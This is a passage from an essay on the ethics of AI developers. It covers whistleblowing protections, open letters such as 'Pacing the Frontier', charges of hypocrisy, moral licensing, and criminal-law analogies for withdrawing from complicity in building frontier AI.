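Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the ACM code of ethics in a 2018 experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants read 11 short stories about ethical problems at work and chose what to do. Telling some of them to consider the code had no observable effect on their decisions.

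The experiment suggests that sending AI developers the ACM code won't make AI safer, but it doesn't show that codes are useless. The stories were hypothetical, and the participants had only just seen the code. On Davis's account, a code works by letting engineers rely on one another to refuse, so he wouldn't expect one person's reading to change much, and an experiment in which people decide alone can't test his account.

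Engineers seem to lack the power to act on their ethical concerns more than they lack moral guidance. For *It's about power* (2023), David Widder, Derrick Zhen, Laura Dabbish and James Herbsleb surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns, which ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even engineers in fairly strong positions often couldn't do anything about their concerns, because of their employers' incentives or their own insecure circumstances. Widder and his colleagues recommend helping engineers build collective power, not just notice problems.

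In a 2023 study, Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics, mostly at technology companies. They found that companies rewarded launching products, that the value of ethics work was hard to measure, and that frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships ethics workers relied on. These workers often had to raise problems at their own risk, and those from marginalised groups felt this risk most.

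Kenyon therefore proposes that the duty to blow the whistle should be stronger for people with more privilege, who are likely to suffer less for it. De George's and Davis's conditions are the same whoever the whistleblower is. Kenyon's proposal seems right for AI companies. A famous researcher with savings and three job offers has much less excuse for silence than a new engineer who would lose her visa. The board is also more likely to listen to the researcher.

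### The price of speaking

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* quotes their argument that, without effective government oversight of AI companies, employees like them are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". Only seven signed by name, including Neel Nanda.

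The letter followed a scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements, under which departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company. The signers asked AI companies to give up such agreements, to set up an anonymous way of reporting risks to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked them not to retaliate against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. This last request is close to De George's third condition, but he assumed that internal channels already existed, while the signers were still asking for them.

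No one has shown that the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 had taken a secret to the newspapers. According to Forlini, Tomek Korbak wrote on social media that he was called into a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, told that the company no longer trusted him, and walked out by a security guard who took his badge. According to NPR, Mikita Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Jasmine Wang says OpenAI told her it dismissed her for accessing an executive's email.

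*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's oversight bodies, gives a fuller account. Korbak was dealing with METR on an unprecedented investigation, for which OpenAI was still making up its rules. Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, so that people can still check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang had permission to use the executive's inbox for recruiting, and had asked IT to remove her access when she no longer needed it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

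OpenAI's account is much shorter. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the recommendations in their letter, such as giving outside auditors access to the company, and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

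If OpenAI is right, it enforced the sort of confidentiality rule that NSPE and ACM also support, but if the researchers are right, it punished them for something much milder than whistleblowing, since OpenAI had itself invited METR to investigate. Either way, the researchers' former colleagues still don't know what they are allowed to tell an outside auditor. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish accusations against former staff, but it could send its specific concerns directly to the three researchers, as Balesni has invited it to do. Korbak says it gave him nothing in writing. OpenAI could also write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations, as the researchers' letter asks.

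### What the law protects

Engineers have better legal protection than they used to, as Scientific American's *When Engineers Become Whistleblowers* points out. But whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and a company can take a serious risk with AI without breaking any law. The signers of the 2024 letter gave this as a reason the ordinary protections weren't enough.

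California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier AI companies from retaliating against certain employees who reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The largest companies must also let these employees report dangers anonymously and must update them every month on what is happening with their reports.

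SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company with the relevant authority, but not reports to a newspaper or a private auditor. So even if Korbak's account is correct, the law may not cover what he told METR. Its special protections also cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most capabilities staff.

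A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover many more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, whether they report to regulators, to Congress or inside the company. Companies couldn't make them sign this protection away.

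European Union law comes closest to meeting De George's test. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, which requires companies to assess and reduce the most serious risks from their general-purpose models. The directive protects employees who go public if they first reported the breach through official channels and nobody took appropriate action in time. If the danger to the public is imminent, they can go public without reporting it first, which would have allowed Boisjoly's phone call. But most frontier developers work outside the EU, in California or London.

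An engineer on a training team in California who found that a model had failed a safety test would probably have to rely on the state's older, general whistleblower law. That law covers all employees, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that somebody has broken a law or regulation. Releasing the model might not be illegal unless it violated the safety framework that SB 53 requires the largest companies to publish and follow. She would be wise to read the framework and talk to a lawyer before talking to anyone else.

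## Professing concern: what signing a statement does, and when the signer is a hypocrite

Premise 5 is that signing a statement neither ends a developer's contribution to building AI nor justifies it. Signing obviously doesn't end the contribution, since most signers of "Pacing the Frontier", the statement of July 2026, presumably went on building AI after it came out. It is less obvious that signing doesn't justify the contribution, because a signature might do some good. How much good it does depends partly on what kind of statement is signed.

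### Assertions, requests and promises

A person who signs a statement may be asserting that something is true, asking somebody to act, or promising to act herself. She ought to believe what she asserts and want what she asks for, but she can later break her word only if she signed a promise.

The best-known assertion about AI is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published in May 2023. Its signers, who included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They didn't ask anyone in particular to do anything. A policymaker later told a campaigner that the sentence could mean the experts just wanted more money for their own research.

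In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, organised a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public strongly supports it. The call is a request, presumably to governments. Geoffrey Hinton signed it, but the heads of the frontier AI companies did not.

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that staff at these two competitors asked their leaders to "stand together" and refuse the same demands. Their letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", then had just over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and about half the signers gave their names. The total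 later reached nearly 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* quotes a demand from other tech workers that Google, Microsoft and Amazon also tell their workers about contracts with immigration agencies.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company", which The Next Web covered in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

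| Text | Kind | Addressed to | What a signer would do to contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement (2023) | Assertion | Nobody in particular | Treat the risk as unimportant |
| Call to prohibit superintelligence (2025) | Request | Governments, by implication | Oppose a ban, or perhaps help to build superintelligence |
| "We Will Not Be Divided" (2026) | Request | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | Volunteer for the military work |
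| "Pacing the Frontier" (2026) | Request, with some assertions | The US government | Oppose tools for slowing down |
| Statement against Anthropic (2026) | Assertion | The public | Recommend Anthropic as safe |

None of these five statements is a promise, so an engineer could sign them all and change nothing about her work without breaking her word.

### What the developers asked for in July 2026

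The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter's signers write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a "real risk" of AI advancing faster than people can understand or control it. They say every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

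The signers don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 1,134 signers on launch day. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. 267 of the signers didn't give their names. The programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324 signers.

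These are small shares of the companies' staff. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signers on the first evening by the number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The last figure is probably too high, because the signers include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. The letter had been public for only a day, so the other 96% of staff at these companies had not necessarily rejected it.

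Senior people signed in much larger proportions. The senior signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team that trains the base models behind Claude. Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Jacob Coxon signed, as did the three safety researchers OpenAI fired two months later. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. Signing can't have felt very rebellious at either company, though the 267 people who withheld their names evidently saw some risk in it.

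Nate Soares went through the letter clause by clause and called it decent by the standards of 2024. The signers begin by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares answered that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%, and that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, somebody would close it immediately. He thought the phrase "to realize AI's potential" treats AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care. He suspected that the public would take "address emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, while many signers meant machines that replace humanity. He also doubted that security measures or oversight would help once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. He would have preferred the signers to say that society may need the option to stop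 before automated research gets out of control.

Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but defended the letter. He thought the ambiguity was deliberate and sensible, because far fewer people would have signed if the letter had said "stop". Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, took a similar view. He found the letter's tone too mild but thought it was close to the best that so many people could agree on. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Thomas's very rough guess that there is a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction.

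However, the mild wording also makes each signature less informative. Leo Gao of OpenAI and Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic both signed, but Gao wrote that we must slow the race down to survive, while Hadfield wrote that the current pace isn't yet dangerous. Anyone who sees only their names on the list can't tell which of them is worried.

### What a signature can achieve

A signature is evidence of what the signer believes. That evidence is strongest when the signer had something to lose by signing, which is why courts sometimes accept second-hand reports of what people said against their own interests. An engineer whose shares depend on confidence in AI has little obvious reason to call it dangerous, unless such warnings are marketing, as some people claim. When her chief executive has already signed the same statement, she risks less by signing, so her signature is weaker evidence of her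 beliefs.

A public list can also create common knowledge, which means that everyone in a group knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If every engineer at OpenAI and Anthropic privately wanted to slow down but thought that hardly anyone else did, none of them would suggest it, and each would take the others' silence as confirmation. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A public list could end it, because everyone can see the list and see that others are reading it too. John Schulman of Thinking Machines said he signed for this reason, and Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination "becomes possible" once people in China, the United States and the various companies see that the others also want to slow down. The Google and OpenAI staff who signed the letter on military AI had the same aim. They wrote that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none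 of us know where the others stand".

Some evidence suggests that learning how many others share a view can change what people do. In a 2020 study, the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that most young married men in Riyadh privately supported women working outside the home, but substantially underestimated how many other men agreed. Men who learned the true figure were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, and months later their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs.

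Someone who is afraid to be among the first to sign can offer to sign if enough others do. These offers can make a big difference, as an example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows. Suppose 100 engineers would each sign a letter after a certain number of others had signed. The first needs nobody else, the second needs one other person, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. The first signs, which persuades the second, and eventually all 100 sign. Now suppose the second engineer is slightly more timid and needs two others. Nobody is willing to sign after the first, so the letter ends up with one signature, although the engineers' opinions have barely changed.

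If they all tell a trusted third party their conditions in advance, the problem disappears. The third party can see that if all 100 sign, each will have 99 co-signers, which meets everyone's conditions. It then publishes all the names at once.

"Pacing the Frontier" provides this kind of assurance only about signers' opinions. An OpenAI engineer now knows that hundreds of people at Anthropic want tools for slowing down, but not how many of them would refuse to train the next model if she refused too. OpenAI's staff gave each other much stronger assurance in November 2023, when the board fired Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. A reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management in this way, and that US policy is much harder to change. Another reader,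 who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that policymakers don't know which issues matter and that credible public signals make it politically safer for them to act.

### Reasons for not signing

People who want to stop the race to superintelligence don't always sign statements that say so. In 2025 some campaigners asked AI safety researchers, mostly outside the frontier companies, to sign a statement in favour of a ban. Some of those who declined agreed with the statement, and the campaigners published replies on LessWrong to their objections.

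Many objections were about wording. Researchers wanted to define an ambiguous term or mention their own main concern. The campaigners replied that every researcher has a different favourite wording, that a change would mean asking all the existing signers again, and that a short statement can draw attention to a problem even if it is a bad tool for thinking about it. A signer can publish her caveats separately. But they conceded that a researcher who thinks the statement misrepresents her views has a good reason not to sign. One commenter said that, before writing anything, the campaigners should have asked researchers what they would be willing to sign.

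Some researchers worried that the ban would be permanent, or that the statement gave no way to lift it. The campaigners answered that no law is permanent and that governments could lift this one in the usual way, after scientists and the public had changed their minds. This doesn't fully answer the worry, because the researchers might reasonably fear that a ban would last long after the danger had passed. The campaigners admitted that this could happen, and gave nuclear power as an example.

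Others wanted to save their political influence for a crisis. One researcher who had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause now thought it had been premature, because early warnings can sound like false alarms. The campaigners replied that people respond well to a crisis only if somebody has prepared them for it, and that the extinction statement was still useful two years later. They seem to be right about assertions, which don't go out of date quickly. But a request for a pause on a particular date soon goes out of date, and if nothing terrible has happened by then, the next request may be harder to make.

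Neel Nanda thought that if safety researchers at Google DeepMind publicly called for a ban, either nobody would notice or senior managers would see them as troublemakers, and they would lose influence over decisions that mattered more. Soares replied that politicians notice the difference between a company's researchers saying that AI is risky and the same researchers asking governments to shut everyone down, "including me". He thought that even 12 respected people at one company doing so could make it easier for others there to speak. Nanda said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 employees were willing to say this.

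Nobody has tested that prediction, because the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for something much weaker. Nanda, who signed it, wrote that having the option to change pace was "obviously good". Still, over a thousand signatures suggest that moderate public statements had become much safer for staff than they seemed in 2025, at least after their companies' leaders joined in.

In an earlier post, the same campaigners had urged the AI safety community to praise people who join AI companies and speak out, and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join and stay quiet. They argued that silence gives an alibi to anyone who took the job for the money. Critics objected that this was a threat, and that peer pressure would push people into saying more than they believed. The second objection is a good one, because an engineer's signature is weaker evidence that she is worried if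 her friends will think badly of her for not signing.

### Are the signers hypocrites?

Someone who fails to live up to her own standards isn't necessarily a hypocrite. A smoker who tells her children not to smoke, and is ashamed of her own habit, suffers from weakness of will. A politician who once opposed nuclear power and now votes for it may have changed his mind. A vegetarian who tests a cancer drug on mice may sincerely care about the mice and think the patients matter more. But a manager who disciplines his staff for long lunches while taking long lunches himself is a hypocrite, unless he has a special reason for taking them.

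The philosopher R. Jay Wallace explained in 2010 what is wrong with the manager who complains about long lunches. Anyone who blames others is committed to examining their own conduct too. The hypocrite doesn't, and so protects himself from the disapproval he directs at others, as if his interests mattered more than theirs. G. A. Cohen pointed out in a 2006 essay that a critic can lose the right to condemn an act by having done the same thing herself or by being partly responsible for the act she condemns. Her criticism may still be true in either case, just as long lunches may be a problem even if the manager is the wrong person to complain about them.

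The charge against developers is that they warn about a danger their own work creates. On Wallace's account this isn't enough to make them hypocrites, because the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" didn't blame anybody. Many of them don't think AI is advancing too fast now. Dean Ball of OpenAI said that he and most of the signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown from some future pace to one still much faster than today's. Developers can want a way to slow AI down and keep building it without contradicting themselves, though building it may still be reckless.

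Cohen's second point is harder for the signers to answer. They say that "intense competitive pressure" stops each company from slowing down, but that pressure comes from the other companies, where many of the other signers work. An Anthropic engineer who complains about the race is complaining partly about the pressure her own work puts on OpenAI. If she also condemns OpenAI for racing, she needs to explain why Anthropic is different.

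Signers who do want everyone to slow down now usually reply, correctly, that wanting this is consistent with not slowing down alone. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), Cohen asked whether well-off people who want the state to redistribute wealth should give their own money away in the meantime. One possible excuse for not giving is that a single gift barely reduces inequality but leaves the giver much worse off relative to her friends. But an egalitarian who keeps her money only fails to help, whereas a developer who keeps working adds to the danger.

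A closer comparison is with a politician who wants strict limits on campaign spending but accepts large donations until the limits become law. Most people wouldn't call her a hypocrite if she would otherwise lose to an opponent of the limits. But they would if she missed the vote on the bill or raised far more than she needed to compete. They would also expect her to admit that she takes the donations. Similarly, a developer who gives this reply should back an actual proposal for slowing everyone down, even if it would hurt her own company, and shouldn't advance the frontier further than she needs to compete. She should also be able to say how many companies would have to stop before she would, since otherwise she could use "I'll stop when everyone does" as an excuse indefinitely.

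She also has to be right that stopping alone would do little good. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving denies this in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. Irving thinks the situation has become so dangerous that nobody should be doing capabilities research at a frontier company, and that when one person or company stops, others find it easier to stop too. Mowshowitz wasn't yet convinced, but said he was much less confident than he had been two weeks earlier.

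### Hubinger and Marks

When Coxon resigned in September 2026, Hubinger and Marks went much further than the letter they had signed. Hubinger gave a figure for the risk and admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Both used their own names while Anthropic, Nolan reports, was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Such warnings are better evidence of sincere belief than a signature on a letter the company had endorsed.

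They also made some people furious. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, accuses Anthropic's staff of announcing that they are building what they believe to be a weapon of mass destruction and have no interest in stopping. Neither Hubinger nor Marks expresses a lack of interest in stopping in the posts Newport quotes. But both stayed at Anthropic, and a calm admission of this kind might understandably sound worse than silence.

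Newport, a computer scientist, doesn't believe that today's kind of AI agent could become superintelligent and wipe out humanity. He thinks the danger comes from a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools and few safety checks and run for days without supervision, and that companies could give these up while losing almost none of their projected revenue. If he's right, developers can't use competition as an excuse for building them. He seems too optimistic about the revenue, since a company that sells agents for complicated work has a strong commercial reason to make them run longer on their own. Even so, developers should be able to say which of their projects competition actually forces on them.

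Hubinger and Marks aren't hypocrites in the ordinary sense, because they aren't pretending to be better than they are. Most people seem to care whether someone is pretending. In experiments that Jillian Jordan and colleagues published in 2017, participants disliked hypocrites mainly because condemning an act falsely suggests that you don't do it yourself. They were much more tolerant of someone who condemned the act and admitted to sometimes doing it. However, admitting to an act only clears someone of hypocrisy, and the act may still be wrong. A drunk driver should stop the car even if he has told his passengers how much he drank.

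The organisers of the November 2026 statement similarly complained that Anthropic as a company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They had published the extinction statement that Amodei signed in 2023, so they could hardly accuse him of hiding the danger. Whether their complaint is fair depends mostly on the race argument. Their signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster, so they presumably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

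Apparent hypocrisy makes people less persuasive, even if the charge is unfair. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber found in 2016 that people were less willing to follow a climate researcher's advice about saving energy if they learned that the researcher had a large carbon footprint. In a later study, they found that a large footprint also reduced support for the public policies the researcher recommended. Politicians may likewise think that if AI developers were really afraid, they would stop. Developers who want governments to act therefore have a reason to leave, or at least to explain clearly why they haven't.

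### Can signing make a developer more blameworthy?

A person is reckless only if she is aware of the risk, so a developer's signature under a warning would help a prosecutor prove that she was reckless. This suggests the odd conclusion that an engineer who signs and keeps working deserves more blame than a colleague who says nothing.

Signing a statement about a risk gives others evidence that the signer knew of it, but doesn't make the signer more to blame for taking it. Suppose two engineers on the same team both think there is a 10% chance that their work will help to kill everyone. One signs a public statement saying so and the other tells nobody. They took the same risk with the same knowledge, so they are equally to blame for building the model. If anything, the second is worse, since she also kept a warning from people who needed it.

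Another reason not to hold honest warnings against people is that they may stop giving them. American courts recognise a similar problem. If somebody falls on a broken step and the owner then repairs it, the injured person generally can't use the repair as evidence that the owner was negligent, partly because that would discourage owners from making repairs. But the rule doesn't protect an owner who wrote a memo about the broken step before the accident and didn't repair it, and the signers' position is closer to that owner's.

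How much a signature proves about what the signer knew depends on the text. Someone who signed "Pacing the Frontier" can't say she had never heard of the danger, but she may have thought it was years away or very unlikely. Some signers added comments that reveal more. A Google employee wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe much more likely. An operations manager at Anthropic listed some facts about the industry, including that nobody knows how to keep machines smarter than people under control, and called the whole enterprise "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Lepora and Goodin's account allows a plea of ignorance, but either signer would find it hard to make one, so any defence they have must be that their own work is justified.

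Signing sometimes changes the facts that bear on a signer's responsibility, though what she does afterwards matters more. An engineer who had never thought about the danger may start thinking about it because a colleague sends her the letter. If she then carries on without a good reason, she is reckless, where before she was at most negligent. A signature can also do harm if it makes the public think that responsible people have everything under control, or persuades a nervous graduate to join the company because so many of its staff seem to care.

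### Do people who sign go on to act?

A common worry is that people sign things instead of doing something more useful. Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza tested this in a series of experiments, published in 2014 as *The Nature of Slacktivism*. In one, they gave some people a poppy to wear in honour of Canadian veterans, others a poppy in an envelope, and a third group nothing, then asked everyone to donate to the veterans. The people with a poppy in an envelope donated the most. Those who wore one in public didn't donate significantly more than those who had nothing.

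Kristofferson and his colleagues think a public gesture satisfies people's desire to look good, so they feel less need to do more, while a private gesture reminds them of their values. The effect faded when people thought about the values they shared with the cause. If AI developers are similar, the 267 who signed anonymously may be more likely to act than the famous people at the top of the list. But donating pocket change is very different from giving up a career, and there is also contrary evidence. In a 2013 study of online petitions about gun control, Yu-Hao Lee and Gary Hsieh found that signers were more likely than non-signers to donate to a related charity.

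Psychologists have also studied moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel free to behave worse afterwards. In a 2009 experiment, Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues found that people who had written a story about themselves using flattering words gave less to charity than people who had used neutral or unflattering ones. Irene Blanken and colleagues tried three times to replicate research from that paper and failed each time. They later combined 91 studies of moral licensing and found a small to moderate effect on average, though published studies tended to show larger effects than unpublished ones. A newer analysis by Amanda Rotella and colleagues found that the effect was much larger when other people were watching. This fits the poppy experiment and suggests that people who sign a public statement may be especially prone to moral licensing.

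Companies that sign statements have a worse record. In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an American lobby group, committing to serve workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal found that the signers' companies broke environmental and labour rules more often than similar companies whose chief executives hadn't signed. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita contacted companies to find out who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, only one said its board had, which suggests that the others didn't expect to change much.

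Rajna Gibson Brandon and colleagues found that investors outside the United States who had signed the United Nations-backed Principles for Responsible Investment held more responsible portfolios than other investors, but that American signatories didn't. A signature therefore seems to mean more in some places than in others, perhaps because customers or regulators check.

AI companies have made promises that outsiders can check too. In 2023 and 2024, 16 of them agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House's request, such as testing their models before release and protecting the weights from theft. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies' public conduct against these commitments in 2025. OpenAI did best, with 83%, but the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores only measure what companies show publicly,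 so some of them may have good security that they don't describe.

Promises to stop matter most here. In a letter that Mowshowitz reprints, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded three companies of theirs. Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause if its models outgrew its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Meta said in 2025 that it would stop developing a model with critical risks it couldn't reduce, and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" at a critical level of capability until it had strong safeguards. Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise by the time of the letter. *The pause Anthropic deleted* recounts that since February 2026 the company's policy has been to pause only if its leaders judge both that it is ahead in the race and that the danger is material. Anthropic's reason was that one careful developer pausing while others went ahead "could result in a world that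 is less safe".

Five months later, Amodei signed a letter asking the US government to help make a collective slowdown possible. The two decisions are consistent, since both rest on the view that slowing down alone is useless or harmful. But in 2023 Anthropic had told the public what it would do itself, and by July 2026 its chief executive was asking the government to act. OpenAI did restrict Astra after deciding that the model might have reached the critical level, which at least partly keeps its promise. But Nolan reports that on 28 August, one month after its chief scientist signed the letter, OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model.

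No one seems to have published a comparison of what the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" and their colleagues did next. It would be useful to know how many signers have since turned down capabilities work, supported a particular bill or refused to approve a launch. Coxon signed in July and resigned in September, while Hubinger signed and stayed. Neither broke a promise, because the letter didn't contain one.

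## Withdrawal: what it takes to stop being complicit

A developer who signs a statement and keeps working is still contributing, but it isn't obvious what she must do to stop being complicit. Resigning ends her future work but doesn't undo what she has already done. Criminal courts have often dealt with this problem, because accomplices sometimes change their minds before a crime takes place.

### What the criminal law requires

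In June 2007 Paul Formella, a high-school student in New Hampshire, agreed to act as a lookout while other students stole maths exams from the floor above. He and two friends looked around for witnesses, then decided that helping was wrong and went downstairs without telling the thieves. In *The State of New Hampshire v. Paul Formella* (2008), the Supreme Court of New Hampshire upheld his conviction as an accomplice.

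New Hampshire's law follows section 2.06 of the Model Penal Code. Under this rule, an accomplice escapes liability if he ends his involvement before the crime and also wholly deprives his help of its effect, warns the police in time, or makes some other proper effort to prevent the crime. The court was willing to assume that Formella had stopped in time. But as far as the thieves knew, he was still keeping watch, so they still had the encouragement he had given them. He didn't have to prevent the theft. He only had to let the thieves know he was leaving, early enough for them to change their minds too. (He also waited for them in the car park and shared the exam questions, which can't have looked much like repentance.)

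How much an accomplice has to do to withdraw depends on how he helped. According to the Code's official commentary, which one of the judges discussed, someone who merely encouraged a crime may be able to cancel the encouragement by objecting in time, while someone who supplied guns has to get them back.

English courts also expect more than a change of mind. In *Regina v Becerra and Cooper* (1975), Becerra had handed Cooper a knife during a burglary. When a tenant surprised them, Becerra said "Come on, let's go" and climbed out of a window. Cooper then stabbed the tenant to death. The Court of Appeal held that Becerra would have had to do something "vastly more effective" to withdraw at that stage.

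*Withdrawal from Attempts* (Krebs, 2024) derives the requirements from English cases. An accomplice must decide voluntarily to withdraw and give the principal clear notice in good time or, failing that, tell the police or the intended victim. The more he has done, the more he must do to withdraw. In *Regina v Whitefield* (1984), the court accepted that a burglar might withdraw simply by telling his partner before the break-in. In *Regina v Rook* (1993), a man who had helped to prepare a murder but stayed away on the day had not withdrawn. A judge remarked in *Regina v Robinson* (2000) that someone who initiates a crime can withdraw from it only in exceptional circumstances.

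If similar standards apply to AI, the founder of a frontier company has to do far more to withdraw than an engineer who joined last year. The remark about guns also applies to both, because the company keeps their work after they leave.

Some American states look at motives too. *Section 53a-10* of the Connecticut General Statutes (2018) requires a "complete and voluntary renunciation" of the criminal purpose. Under the Model Penal Code's similar rule for attempted crimes, a renunciation isn't complete if the person has only postponed the crime or switched to a similar target. By that standard, developers haven't withdrawn from building frontier AI if they leave one frontier company to join another or to start their own, as Anthropic's founders did when they quit OpenAI in 2021. The founders may have had good reasons, but they need to justify starting Anthropic and can't rely on having left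 OpenAI.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The most obvious difference is that building frontier AI is legal, so an engineer can't call the police about it. Governments have also already heard the general warning. She can still make a "proper effort" to prevent the harm by giving regulators details they don't have, or by supporting a law that would stop her old company.

Accomplices have to withdraw before the crime is committed, and repenting afterwards doesn't help them. A burglary happens once, but an AI company endangers people with one model after another. An engineer who resigns in September can therefore withdraw from the models her company hasn't built yet, but not from the one it released in June. If she was reckless to work on that one, she is still to blame for it.

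Models trained after an engineer leaves may still contain her work. Krebs gives an example of someone who puts poison in one of many bottles for a victim to drink later. The poisoner can change his mind and remove the bottle in time, but simply leaving the house wouldn't be enough. An engineer who has invented a better training method is in a worse position, because she can't take it back. Her colleagues know how it works, and if she published it, anyone else can learn it.

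Hardly any experienced developer could withdraw if doing so always required her to cancel all the effects of her help. German law has a more useful rule. Krebs explains that a person who takes part in an attempted crime with others, then makes a voluntary and earnest effort to prevent it, escapes liability for the attempt if the others commit the crime independently of his contribution. This rule suits an engineer whose company no longer uses her work. She wouldn't have to succeed in stopping the project, but she would have to try, and resigning alone wouldn't count as trying.

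A court must also decide whether an accomplice is guilty or not, and in England a successful withdrawal leads to a complete acquittal. Moral blame, however, comes in degrees. Krebs discusses a view of withdrawal that suits moral blame better, on which the person did wrong and was to blame, but society no longer needs to punish him. One reason for leniency is that it encourages people to stop, and another is that someone who stops has shown that he is less dangerous. Critics who want developers to leave should take the first reason seriously. If they treat a developer who resigned in 2026 exactly like one who is still there in 2030, developers have one less reason to resign.

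### Vaccines and tainted origins

Scientists developed some vaccines using cells descended from fetuses aborted decades ago. The Catholic Church considers abortion a grave wrong, but the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Dignitas Personae* (2008) allowed Catholic parents to give their children these vaccines if a child's health was in danger. Catholic Online's *Church Encourages Biomedicine which Respects Human Dignity* reports that this permission came with the condition that everyone has a duty to make their disagreement known and to ask for alternatives.

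In December 2020 the Congregation applied the same reasoning to Covid-19 vaccines. Its note allowed Catholics to take the vaccines in question if no others were available, because their cooperation with the abortions was remote and the pandemic was a serious danger. It added that taking a vaccine doesn't imply approval of abortion.

Parents may use the vaccine because their child is in danger and they had nothing to do with the abortion. If they use it, they must also object, but the objection isn't what makes using it permissible. If the child were in no danger, or if the parents had arranged the abortion themselves, a letter to the manufacturer wouldn't make using it permissible. Similarly, a worried developer can't justify her work by signing a statement, though she may owe the public a signature even when she has a good justification.

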